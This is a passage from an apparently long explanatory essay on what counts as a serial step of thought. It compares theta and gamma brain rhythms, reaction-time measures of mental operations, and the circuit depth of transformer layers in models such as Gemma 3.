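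Liebe and colleagues found a possible explanation by training artificial recurrent networks on a similar task. Theta-like oscillations emerged, with phases that again depended on position but mostly did not follow the order of the list. Each stimulus reset the oscillation of the units that responded to it, so their phase depended on when the stimulus had arrived. If pictures arrive 400 milliseconds apart and the oscillation runs at 3.5 cycles a second, each picture arrives 1.4 cycles after the last. If the first arrives at the start of a cycle, the second arrives 0.4 of the way through one, the third 0.8 and the fourth 0.2. The neurons then keep firing in the order 1-4-2-3. This rule predicted the order correctly for 56% of the units in the networks but only 25% of the patients' neurons, which is still more than chance.

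These results don't rule out an ordered code. Liebe and colleagues could compare each neuron only with the theta rhythm at its own electrode, and they rarely recorded several suitable neurons that shared one rhythm. But under an ordered code, a single neuron should also fire later in the cycle the later its picture came in the list, and they tested that directly. They point out that earlier studies that found matching orders did not explicitly ask people to memorise the order and did not record single neurons. So far, the evidence is mixed on whether the human brain goes through a list item by item within each theta cycle.

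### Left and right in alternate theta cycles

If each theta cycle were a step, we might expect its content to change from one cycle to the next. *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus* (Kay, Chung et al., 2020) reports a case of this in rats. The rats ran up the central arm of a maze to a fork, where they had to turn left and right on alternate trips to get a reward. As they approached the fork, the place cells for the left arm fired in one theta cycle and those for the right arm in the next, with each cycle lasting about 125 milliseconds.

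To see whether the whole population alternated, Kay and colleagues used all the spikes to work out which location was active at each moment, then looked for alternation that lasted at least four cycles. Some of these runs would arise by chance, since a fair coin alternates over four tosses one time in eight, so they shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times. They found that so much alternation was very unlikely to be an accident (p = 0.0034). Of the 141 periods they detected, 93 were also individually significant.

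The evidence is mixed on whether the rats were weighing up their options, one per cycle. Individual cells were more likely to skip every other cycle when the rat was approaching the fork than when it was coming back. Cells representing the path not taken were active mainly in the second half of the theta cycle, when place cells normally represent places ahead of the animal. But the activity didn't reliably predict which way the rat would turn, and the alternation continued while the animals ran at speed, without the pauses and head movements that researchers usually associate with deliberation.

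*Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. The medial entorhinal cortex, a main source of input to the hippocampus, also has theta sweeps. Vollan and colleagues showed in 2025 that these sweeps alternate between the left and right of the animal's heading from one cycle to the next, even when the animal is exploring freely, and that something similar happens in REM sleep.

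Nakano and colleagues built a simulation to test whether this could produce Kay and colleagues' result. In the second half of every theta cycle, a point moved away from the simulated rat at 8 metres a second, 20 degrees to the left or right of its heading. With 10 cycles a second, the point ended up 40 centimetres away, about 14 centimetres to one side. It could pass through the walls of the maze. Place cells fired more the closer their place fields were to the point. When the researchers decoded these spikes in the standard way, which allows only locations on the maze, the decoded position appeared to move into the left and right arms in turn, even though the simulation included no planning.

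Nakano and colleagues then analysed Vollan and colleagues' recordings of both areas in rats on a similar maze. The two areas alternated together, with the entorhinal cortex slightly ahead. They did so at the fork, but also on return trips, when the correct route was fixed, and at corners where the rat could turn only one way. So alternation alone is not evidence that a rat is considering two plans. Planning could still strengthen or redirect the alternation, which might be why Kay and colleagues saw more skipping before the fork than after it. Nakano and colleagues challenge only the view that the alternation specifically reflects planning.

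### What one cycle passes on to the next

Even if theta cycles were perfectly regular, a cycle would be a serial step only if the next cycle required its result. When sweeps alternate, a left sweep makes a right sweep more likely to follow, but this kind of dependence can arise without using what the left sweep represented. In the network model in *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession*, neurons that have just fired become harder to excite for a while, so after a sweep into the left arm, the next sweep goes right. The second sweep would be the same whether the first had represented food or an empty arm.

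A pedestrian who looks left and then right before crossing a road is in a similar position. Looking right doesn't depend on what the pedestrian saw on the left, and a pedestrian with eyes on both sides of the head could look both ways at once. The decision to cross depends on both looks. Another part of a rat's brain might likewise add up what successive sweeps represent, like the running total of 1,024 numbers, with each update using the previous one. The cycles still wouldn't be necessary, because a larger network could evaluate both arms at the same time and then combine the results. A better sign of serial computation would be a sweep that continues the path from where the previous cycle ended, or one that goes somewhere else because the previous sweep reached a dead end.

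The steps in the theta-gamma code depend on each other even less. In the four-digit example, the neurons for 9 fire after those for 3, but their firing doesn't depend on the 3, and the next theta cycle repeats the same list.

A gamma cycle could come closer to a serial step if its result depended on the previous cycle's. With constant input, the competition in the example above would keep selecting the same cells, and further rounds would add nothing. But if the cells that fired also excited their neighbours, they would change which cells fire in the next round. This requires recurrent connections, which can also pass on results without any rhythm, so gamma would at most set the pace of a loop that was already there. Spyropoulos and colleagues observed that large gamma cycles persist, but this isn't evidence that each cycle computes with the last one's result, because an oscillation can persist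 without computing anything.

The gamma cycle is also smaller and more uniform. It takes about two synaptic hops, from excitatory to inhibitory cells and back, and most cells fire at most once per cycle, which limits the work done. A theta cycle of 125 milliseconds fits 12 to 25 hops of 5 to 10 milliseconds each, and several gamma cycles. It may also contain a serial step. *Frequency matters* discusses the hypothesis that a theta cycle is one "cognitive moment" in which a rat's hippocampus first takes in sensory data and then retrieves memories and makes predictions. If the predictions depend on the data, the clearest dependence is between the two halves of a cycle, not between successive cycles.

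Theta is slower and more variable in people than in rats, so we can't assume that people also go through 8 theta cycles a second. The effects that Liebe and colleagues found were strongest at 2 to 3 cycles a second. At that speed, a theta cycle of 400 milliseconds would have room for 16 gamma cycles of 25 milliseconds, so the code could hold far more items than people can usually remember. The 150 milliseconds of visual processing in the experiment with animal photographs would take up less than half of such a cycle.

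## Elementary mental operations measured by reaction time

To decide whether 4 + 2 is greater than 5, most people first add and then compare. Psychologists call steps like these elementary mental operations. They last tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which researchers usually estimate by timing people's responses. Of the candidate units in the brain, they most resemble the steps in a written chain of reasoning.

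### Splitting a reaction time into stages

A reaction time covers seeing, deciding and moving. In the nineteenth century, Franciscus Donders isolated single operations by subtracting one reaction time from another. For example, if people take 220 milliseconds to press a button when any light comes on, and 300 when they first have to check that the light is green, the check takes 80 milliseconds. The method works only if adding the check doesn't change how people do the rest of the task.

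In 1969 the psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed making operations harder instead of adding or removing them. Suppose blurring a digit slows people's responses by 30 milliseconds, and an awkward button slows them by 40. If reading the digit and choosing the button are separate stages in sequence, both changes together should slow responses by 70 milliseconds. If the combined delay is different, researchers using Sternberg's method infer that both changes affect the same stage.

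A later version of the method can also detect parallel stages, as Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. Suppose two operations take 100 milliseconds each and start together, and the response can't begin until both finish. Slowing the first by 30 milliseconds delays the response by 30, and slowing the second by 40 delays it by 40, but slowing both also delays it by only 40. A combined delay smaller than the sum of the separate delays is therefore a sign of parallel processing.

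### Searching a memorised list

The best-known measurement of a mental operation comes from Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966). Eight students saw a list of one to six digits, each for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. They pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it hadn't. They chose the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials. Their average reaction time in milliseconds was close to

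RT = 397 + 38 · s

where s is the number of digits in the list. A straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. In a second experiment, students kept the same list for many trials, and the slope was again 38 milliseconds.

Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at 38 milliseconds each, or about 26 a second. The other 397 milliseconds of the reaction time are spent seeing the test digit, responding and doing anything else that doesn't depend on the length of the list. People search about four times as fast as they can silently name digits, so they probably don't search by reciting the list.

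If people stopped as soon as they found the digit, they would search about half the list on average when the list contained it, so the slope for "yes" answers would be half the slope for "no" answers. The slopes were about equal, which suggests that people search the whole list even after finding a match. Sternberg pointed out that searching the whole list could be efficient if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the search.

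But a parallel search can produce the same straight line. Sternberg did rule out one kind, in which all the comparisons start together and run independently, each as fast as it would alone. The response has to wait for the slowest, so longer lists still take longer, but each extra digit adds less. If comparison times follow an exponential distribution with mean m, for example, the slowest of s comparisons takes on average

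m · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s)

The second digit adds m/2 and the sixth only m/6. Sternberg's reaction times rose too steeply for any search of this kind.

Townsend points out that reaction time can also rise with the number of items in a parallel search, if the comparisons share a limited capacity. Suppose one comparison takes 38 milliseconds alone, and four at once each run at a quarter of the speed. All four finish after 152 milliseconds. In a serial search, they would finish after 38, 76, 114 and 152 milliseconds. The response comes at the same time in both cases, so we can't tell from the reaction time which search happened. More realistic versions let comparison times vary at random. Townsend concludes that the rise in reaction time shows a limit on capacity, which may or may not come from serial processing.

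Even if people do search one digit at a time, the comparisons fail the condition of dependence. Comparing the test digit with a remembered 3 doesn't require the result of comparing it with a 7, and if Sternberg is right, the search continues through the whole list even after a match.

Later studies have found similar averages. *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures* gives a mean slope of 37 milliseconds per item for visual versions of the task. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* also found 37 milliseconds for letters, within the range of 29 to 65 from earlier studies. But unexpectedly many individuals had negative slopes, responding faster to longer lists. A comparison can't take negative time, so an individual's slope must also reflect something else, even if only noise.

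### The 50-millisecond rule cycle

Another estimate comes from ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that John Anderson and colleagues developed. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* describes it as a set of modules for jobs such as seeing, remembering and keeping track of goals. Each module puts its results in a buffer, a small store that the rest of the system can read. If-then rules called productions respond to the buffers' contents. In the arithmetic example, one rule might be "if the goal is to add 2 and the digit is 4, retrieve 4 + 2 from memory". When memory returns 6, another rule can start the comparison with 5.

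ACT-R applies one rule at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds. Within each cycle, however, the system checks the "if" parts of tens of thousands of rules at once, according to *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*. The modules also work in parallel, and Anderson (2008) attributes some of the seriality to the need to pass information between them.

Nobody measured the 50 milliseconds per rule directly. To model a task, researchers write the rules a person might use, add up the times for rules, perception, memory and movement, and compare the total with people's reaction times. They normally keep the time per rule at 50 milliseconds across tasks and adjust other times, such as memory retrieval time. But researchers can't tell from the total how many rules a person used. Four rules and a 150-millisecond retrieval take 350 milliseconds, and so do three rules and a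 200-millisecond retrieval. Two other models of thought, Soar and EPIC, use a similar cycle time, which is some support for the figure, though their designers also relied on human reaction times.

ACT-R's developers and others have proposed that the cortex holds the contents of the buffers, and that the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help select actions, respond to the pattern of those contents by selecting a rule. The thalamus would then pass the result back to the cortex, changing the buffers for the next cycle.

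Signals can go round this loop in much less than 50 milliseconds. *Modeling and Theories of Pathophysiology and Physiology of the Basal Ganglia–Thalamic–Cortical System* gives times for the part that controls movement. A signal from the motor cortex reaches the input side of the basal ganglia after 3 milliseconds, the output side after 7, the thalamus after 10.5 and the cortex again after 14. About three and a half circuits would fit into one 50-millisecond rule cycle. If the proposal is right, a rule may take several circuits, or most of its time may go into competition between rules and waiting for activity in the cortex to settle.

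### The delay to a second task

When people do two tasks in quick succession, the second response is delayed, an effect psychologists call the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is a central bottleneck, in which people can perceive two things at once and make two movements at once but can choose only one response at a time.

Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, gave 26 people two tasks. In one, they moved their eyes to one of eight positions depending on which sound they heard. In the other, they pressed one of eight buttons depending on a colour. Responses in the second task took 1,072 milliseconds when it began 1,500 milliseconds after the first, and 1,607 milliseconds when it began only 300 milliseconds after. Responses in the first task were only 32 milliseconds slower with the shorter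 gap.

The 535-millisecond delay lets us estimate how long the first task occupied the bottleneck. If perceiving the second stimulus took 100 milliseconds, that stimulus was ready 400 milliseconds after the first one appeared. It then waited another 535, so the first task occupied the bottleneck until about 935 milliseconds. If perceiving the first stimulus also took 100 milliseconds, choosing a response to it took over 800. That is enough time for 16 ACT-R rules to fire, so what looks like one operation in a dual-task experiment may contain many smaller ones.

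Yue and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains every 199 milliseconds. Activity specific to each task overlapped in time in the early sensory areas but queued in a network of frontal and parietal areas active in many kinds of demanding task. This is good evidence that the delay arises after perception. But as with the memorised digits, queuing doesn't show that one task depends on the other, since the right button for a colour doesn't depend on where the eyes should go.

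The brain may share its capacity between the two tasks instead of finishing one first, an ambiguity that also arises in memory scanning. Sharing should slow the first task too, but Yue and colleagues found very little slowing. However, *Efficient multitasking* describes experiments in which some central processing of the second task went on during the supposed bottleneck. Practice shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it.

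### Chaining two operations

A better test of dependence is a task in which the second operation needs the result of the first. In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) asked people to add 2 to a digit, or subtract 2 from it, and compare the result with 5. People did the operations roughly in order, but the comparison seemed to start before the arithmetic had finished, and it initially used the digit on the screen. For 4 + 2, the comparison first points to "smaller than 5", although the correct answer is "larger".

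Sackur and Dehaene also found that each operation could proceed without conscious perception of the digit, but chaining the two required it. Chaining also seems to take extra time. *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations* (Fan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) compared dependent pairs of tasks with independent ones. The dependent pairs took longer, even after allowing for the ordinary dual-task delay, and their reaction times varied more.

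The experiment shows that people can carry out two dependent steps, but the problem needs only one. Checking whether the original digit is greater than 3 gives the same answer as adding 2 and checking whether the result is greater than 5, so someone who noticed this could skip the addition.

### The human Turing machine

How could a brain in which billions of neurons work in parallel carry out such a chain? Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, propose an answer named after Alan Turing's imaginary computer, which performs one simple operation at a time. They suggest that each mental step goes roughly like this:

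1. Neurons that represent what a person perceives and remembers work in parallel and supply evidence about what to do next.
2. Groups of neurons called accumulators add up this evidence. Each group stands for a different production, like the rules in ACT-R, and they compete.
3. The winning production changes the activity of the sensory and memory neurons.
4. The next step begins from this new state.

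The third point implies that each step depends on the one before it, because each competition uses a state that the previous one helped to create. The second point suggests why the steps vary in duration. If evidence arrives at a steady rate r and an accumulator wins when it reaches a threshold θ, the step takes θ/r, so a step with evidence half as strong takes twice as long.

An earlier simulation with spiking neurons shows how such a system could create the dual-task delay. In *The Brain's Router* (2010), Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues connected two senses to a "router", a group of accumulators that links stimuli to responses. Other neurons held the instructions for each task and determined which parts of the router could accumulate evidence. The second stimulus passed through the sensory stages normally, but because the instruction neurons inhibited each other, its representation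 then waited in a memory buffer until the first response. The model reproduced the pattern of human reaction times, but its designers built in the competition between instructions, so it shows only that a parallel network can queue tasks this way.

Zylberberg and colleagues estimated that a chained step takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, two to ten times as long as an ACT-R rule. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and Roelfsema, 2013) presents a further model of how neurons might store a value such as x = 5, retrieve it later, and check whether two values are equal. The model combines these operations to do simple arithmetic and rearrange blocks.

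### Finding stages in brain signals

Reaction times show only when a whole task ends. Anderson and other researchers have developed methods for finding the task's stages from brain recordings. *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* describes a version for electrical and magnetic recordings. It assumes that each stage begins with a burst of activity, typically 50 milliseconds long, that has its own pattern across the sensors. The bursts come in the same order on every trial, but the gaps between them vary. The method searches for the patterns and gaps that best fit all the trials together.

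Fincham, Lee and Anderson (2019), in *Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states*, tested a related method for brain scans on a task whose boundaries they already knew, and the method located those boundaries accurately. In another experiment, people memorised 32 word pairs and later had to distinguish them from new pairings of the same words. *Thalamic bursts modulate cortical synchrony locally to switch between states* reports five stages for this task.

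The number of stages an analysis finds depends partly on its settings. *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* (den Otter, Dame and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 24 people who named the colour of a square by pressing a button and then judged the pitch of a tone. In the colour task, the method found six events when the burst length was set to 20 milliseconds and three when it was set to 60. The average response took 571 milliseconds, which three events divide into four intervals averaging about 140 milliseconds, and six events into seven averaging about 80. Den Otter and colleagues chose 50 milliseconds because slightly shorter and longer bursts also gave three events in both tasks. They called these events encoding, central and response.

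Den Otter and colleagues then looked at trials on which the tone came only 300 milliseconds after the square. The six events occurred in six different orders, and in five of these the second task began before the response event of the first. The first response was also faster in some orders than in others. They conclude that people switch between strategies from trial to trial, and that there is no fixed bottleneck.

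The evidence doesn't quite justify that conclusion. In five of the six orders, the central event of the first task came before that of the second, as the bottleneck theory predicts. The events also don't show how long an operation lasted, so we can't tell whether two central operations ran at the same time. When someone takes longer over the first response, the second task has more time to start before that response, so the overlap may be a result of slow responses rather than their cause. The study better supports an argument against averaging over trials, which can make a variable process look like a fixed sequence.

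### How well a mental operation works as a unit

The table compares the main estimates. The third column assumes 5 to 10 milliseconds per synaptic hop.

| Candidate | Duration | Hops that would fit | Does the next one need its result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a remembered digit | 38 ms | 4–8 | No |
| ACT-R rule | 50 ms | 5–10 | Often |
| Interval between events in the colour task | 80–140 ms | 8–28 | Probably |
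| Chained operation | 100–500 ms | 10–100 | Yes, though the two can overlap |

A chained operation meets the condition of dependence better than a gamma or theta cycle does, because we can tell from people's answers that they used the intermediate result. But chained operations vary much more than these cycles do, both in how long they take and in what they involve. Choosing among eight unfamiliar responses can take over 800 milliseconds, while other operations take a tenth of that, and adding two numbers has little in common with finding a word in memory.

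Whether a mental operation is indivisible depends on the size of the steps we want to count. Synaptic hops inside an operation don't make it divisible in this sense, because they are a different kind of step. But if a 300-millisecond operation consists of six ACT-R rules, each of which changes what the next one works on, then the operation is itself a chain of smaller steps of the same kind. One second of thought would then contain 20 steps if we count rules, but only two to ten if we count chained operations.

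## The transformer layer and its attention and MLP parts

Google's Gemma 3 1B produces each token in 26 serial steps if a step is a layer, 52 if a step is one attention or MLP part, and up to 4,490 if a step is a gate that takes at most two numbers. The layer seems the natural choice because designers build models by stacking copies of it. It also meets the condition of dependence, since each layer uses the previous layer's output.

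Theorists have another reason to count layers. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes a transformer as alternating between computation at each token and communication between tokens. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) compares this with a network of computers that works in rounds. In each round, every computer works on its own small memory, and then they all exchange messages at once. The paper proves that a transformer with R + 1 layers can do whatever such a network does in R rounds, and that a network can imitate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. One layer therefore corresponds roughly to one round. But the theory allows any amount of computation between messages, so it doesn't determine how many steps a layer contains.

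### Running attention and MLP side by side

In a standard layer, the MLP has to wait for attention. Some designs remove this wait by giving both parts the same input:

h_new = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h)

Google explored this parallel layout on a large scale in its PaLM models, according to Scotti and Carman's *Towards Parallelising Pre-Trained Transformers*. Cohere also uses it, and reports in *Command A* (2025) that it performs as well as the standard layout with significantly higher throughput. A model's layer count doesn't show which layout it has. Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, but a token goes through 32 parts in a row in Pythia, which has the parallel layout, and 64 in Mistral, which has the standard one.

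The parallel layout changes what a layer can do. In "Water boils at a hundred", attention can bring the fact that the sentence is about water into the stream for "hundred", but no MLP can use it until the next layer. This delay presumably matters little in a model with dozens of layers. A good language model therefore doesn't need the MLP to wait for attention in every layer, though most models are built that way. But Cohere trained its model with the parallel layout, so its result doesn't show that we could rewire a trained standard model without loss.

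Designers like the parallel layout because large models run on several chips at once, and it reduces communication between them. Each chip holds a slice of every part's weights and computes a partial result, and the chips must add up these results before the next part can start. *First Attentions Last* (2025) points out that a standard layer needs two of these exchanges. A parallel layer needs only one, so an 80-layer model needs 80 exchanges per token instead of 160.

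An exchange between chips differs from a serial step. *Parallel Track Transformers* (2026) proposes dividing a model into several smaller transformers so that chips exchange results less often. The layers within each small transformer still run in order, so there are fewer exchanges than parts in the chain.

### The gates inside a layer

To count arithmetic operations instead, we can use the rules that gave the toy network in the second section a depth of 9. Multiplying two numbers takes one step, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. In Gemma 3 1B, the stream for each token consists of 1,152 numbers, so a sum over all of them takes 11 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues follow the longest path through a layer whose attention covers 512 tokens:

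1. Normalisation rescales the stream so that its numbers have a standard size. This requires a sum of 1,152 squares and six other operations, which makes 17 steps.
2. Attention takes 71. The model computes three lists for each token, called the query, key and value (12 steps), normalises the queries and keys (14), and adjusts them for position and scale (3). It compares each query with the keys of earlier tokens (9), turns the results into weights that add up to 1 (11), uses the weights to add up the values (10), and converts the total back into the format of the stream (12).
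3. The model normalises the result and adds it to the stream, in 18 steps.
4. It normalises the stream again before the MLP, in 17.
5. The MLP takes 28 steps: 12 to expand the list to 6,912 numbers, 2 for the nonlinear function and a multiplication, and 14 to shrink it again.
6. Another normalisation and addition take 18.

The layer takes 169 sequential gates, of which 106 are in attention and its normalisations and 63 are in the MLP and its normalisations. If the two parts ran in parallel, the layer would still take 106 sequential gates. The parallel layout would therefore save only 37% of the sequential gates, although it would reduce the number of sequential parts from two to one.

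For other sizes, the depth of a layer is

45 + 7·log₂ D + 2·log₂ H + log₂ M + 2·log₂ T

where D is the width of the stream, H the length of a query, M the width of the expanded list in the MLP and T the number of tokens that attention covers. Each logarithm is rounded up. Because logarithms grow slowly, a layer in a large model is hardly deeper than one in a small model:

| Model | Layers | Gates in sequence for T tokens | At full text length | Per layer |
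|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 | 188 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 9% more gates in sequence per layer. Lengthening the text from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 adds only 140 gates to the 27B model's sequence, or about 1%, because only ten of its 62 layers attend to the whole text, and each doubling of the length adds two gates to each of those ten. Counting layers is therefore enough if we only want to compare one Gemma model with another.

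### Two counts for the same model

Redwood Research gives a simpler formula for a standard transformer with L layers:

depth ≈ L · (4·⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the width of the stream, S is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, with a width of 1,152 and a text of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. It assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, but only four of Gemma's 26 layers do. Redwood's detailed count is 1,954.

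| Gemma 3 1B | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and its normalisations, 512 tokens | 106 | 45 |
| MLP and its normalisations | 63 | 28 |
| Layer that attends to 512 tokens | 169 | 73 |
| Layer that attends to 32,768 tokens | 181 | 79 |
| Whole model | 4,490 | 1,954 |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of gates. Redwood's gates take two 32-bit inputs, and Gemma uses 16-bit numbers, so one gate can take four numbers at once. Computing a weighted sum of 1,152 numbers with fixed weights then takes 10 steps instead of 12.

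But most of the gap comes from the order of operations rather than the gates. Normalisation multiplies a whole list by a single factor, so a circuit can compute the factor while the next multiplication is under way and apply it afterwards. In a line-by-line comparison of the two counts, this kind of rearrangement accounts for roughly 80 of the 96 steps that Redwood saves per layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure is an upper bound, and their gates would also allow most of this rearrangement, giving a shallower circuit.

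The longest path through a transformer layer contains 12 large sums. If a gate could add any number of inputs in one step, as a neuron does with the currents from its synapses, each sum would take one step. The layer's depth would fall from 169 steps to 57 and would no longer depend on the length of the text.

The two normalisation routines in each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how a count of gates can mislead. Each routine works on only sixteen numbers and has no learned weights, but together they add up to 12,200 steps over 61 layers, more than the depth of Gemma 3 27B. Leaving them out shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because another long path runs alongside them. Redwood Research notes that if gates took 256-bit inputs, one gate could replace the hundred steps of a whole routine, since two such inputs hold all sixteen numbers, though other parts of the definition would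 then have to change. Redwood also suggests weighting each path by the amount of arithmetic on it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with many separate MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their automatic depth calculator on a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token, and about 11 billion active parameters. The calculated depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The calculator misses some shortcuts and gives results about 28% higher than the count by hand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less serial depth than dense ones.

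The mixture-of-experts model is 64% shallower than Gemma in total but only 38% shallower per layer, because it has 28 layers and Gemma has 48. Its depth per layer is 146 gates, compared with 235 for Gemma. The text lengths also differ, at 512 tokens for the mixture-of-experts model and 128,000 for Gemma. By the formula in the table, cutting Gemma's text to 512 tokens would remove only 128 gates in total, leaving about 230 per layer.

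The experts may not be responsible for the rest of the difference either, since choosing between them should, if anything, add steps. Gemma normalises the output of each part as well as the input, and it normalises queries and keys. By a hand count, these extra normalisations account for 50 of the 179 gates in most layers of the 12B model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their mixture-of-experts model "vanilla" and list no extra normalisations in its specifications. If it lacks them, most of the remaining gap disappears.

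Mixture-of-experts models don't necessarily have fewer layers than dense models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists one from November 2026 with 594 billion parameters (17 billion active) and 48 layers, the same number of layers as Gemma 3 12B.

### How much of the depth a model uses

These figures give the length of the longest path through a network as designed, but a trained model may not need all the steps on that path to happen in order. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reviews experiments that tested this. Models usually still performed well when researchers skipped a layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, except at the first and last layers. One team removed half the layers of a model with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Performance on mathematics suffered much more.

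Csordás, Manning and Potts used mathematics problems in most of their experiments. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, ten school-level word problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the contributions of the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them considerably, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. But the later layers were just as important for the model's prediction, so they seem to do necessary work that mostly doesn't depend on the layers around them.

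Csordás and colleagues applied the model's output stage to the stream after each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. From about the middle of the stack, these predictions became increasingly similar to the final one. The second half apparently refines the probabilities for the next token. It also contributes little to later tokens. When the researchers skipped a second-half layer only for the earlier part of a text, the computation for the rest hardly changed, except for a few layers at the top.

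Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025), in *FFN Fusion*, tested more directly whether layers have to run in sequence. They started from Llama 3.1 405B and removed many of its attention parts, which left 50 layers in a row with only an MLP. Normally each MLP would work on the output of the one before. They arranged 49 of them into four groups, gave all the MLPs in a group the same input, and added up their outputs:

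h_new = h + MLP₁(h) + MLP₂(h) + … + MLPₙ(h)

A group of this kind is mathematically the same as one wide MLP, so 49 steps became 4. The model's MMLU score dropped from 84.23 to 82.76, and further training raised it to 85.17. Removing the 49 MLPs would have damaged the model severely, so its performance depended on their computations but little on the order in which they ran. Bercovich and colleagues used four groups because of the memory limits of their chips, so fewer groups might also work.

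The fused model produced 70.92 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 63.38 before fusion. The gain is only 12% because the fused model still does all the arithmetic of the 49 MLPs. Fusion saved 1.7 of 15.8 milliseconds per token, or about 37 microseconds for each of the 45 steps removed, by reducing the number of exchanges between chips and giving each chip larger blocks of work.

Complete layers seem to be harder to rearrange. Scotti and Carman took three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran either two or four consecutive layers in parallel. Mistral 7B stayed close to its original scores on most tests and improved on one, but Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B lost more. Further training of Mistral and Llama recovered only part of the loss. In some versions, the model ran each group of layers repeatedly, so that every layer could use what the others had produced in the previous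 round. This repetition affected the results more than the choice between adding and averaging the outputs, which suggests that neighbouring layers do partly depend on each other's outputs.

None of this lowers the circuit depth of the original models, because the rearranged networks compute slightly different functions. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025), which also runs trained layers in parallel, notes that its version is not numerically equivalent to the original. Redwood Research allows small changes such as different rounding, but a shallower model that only matches the original's test scores doesn't count. The experiments are evidence about how many sequential steps a model needs to perform well, which is arguably more relevant to thinking speed than exact equivalence.

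If models used layers as steps in a chain of reasoning, harder problems should depend more on the higher layers. Csordás and colleagues found no such shift in mathematics problems of different difficulty or in factual questions that required different numbers of look-ups, with 20 examples at each level. They also trained simple linear functions to predict the streams of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model resembled the middle of the other. The deeper model seems to spread much the same computation over more, smaller steps. If so, a layer is not a consistent unit across models, even though its gate count hardly varies.

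Depth still appears to be useful. Among 132 publicly available models, deeper ones generally scored higher, even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for other aspects of size. When they trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics alone, the models did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The architecture therefore allows models to use layers as successive steps, but training on general text may discourage this.

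### Sixteen look-ups in six layers

Even when a task is a chain of dependent steps, a model may not need a layer for each. Sanford and colleagues demonstrated this with a puzzle about strings of letters such as

b a e b c a b e b d e a

The first look-up goes from the last letter, a, to the previous a, and then to the letter after it, which is b. The second goes from that b to the previous b, and then to the letter after it, which is c. Each look-up starts where the one before ended, so k look-ups seem to require k steps in a row.

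A transformer can follow a chain of k look-ups in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. The first two layers work out where one look-up leads from every position in the string at once. In the next layer, each position fetches the result stored at its destination, which gives the outcome of two look-ups. Each further layer doubles the number of look-ups, to four, then eight, then sixteen. The method uses fewer layers but more computation, because it computes look-ups from every position, including those that the chain never visits.

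Small transformers learned to do this from examples. Sanford and colleagues trained them on strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Models with four layers could do up to 4 look-ups, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results of the doubling method. Since the fifth and sixth layers each doubled the maximum, there is no fixed number of look-ups per layer.

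Under a widely believed conjecture about networks of computers, transformers of limited width can't do much better than log k layers as the problem grows. Recurrent networks need about k layers unless they are very wide. The doubling method works because the string contains every possible starting point, so the model can compute all the jumps in advance. Merging Mamba's updates in pairs relies on a similar idea. If each step applies a complicated function to a new number, preparing an answer for every possible input may take far too much computation.

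### Two-step factual questions

Language models also have to look up facts stored in their weights. Suppose a model has to answer "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" in a single forward pass. It could find Texas in one layer and Austin in a later one, but only if the fact about the capital is stored after the layer that finds Texas, since the earlier layers have already run. If the model stores state capitals in earlier layers, it needs a second copy in a later one. It could also have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which turns two steps into one.

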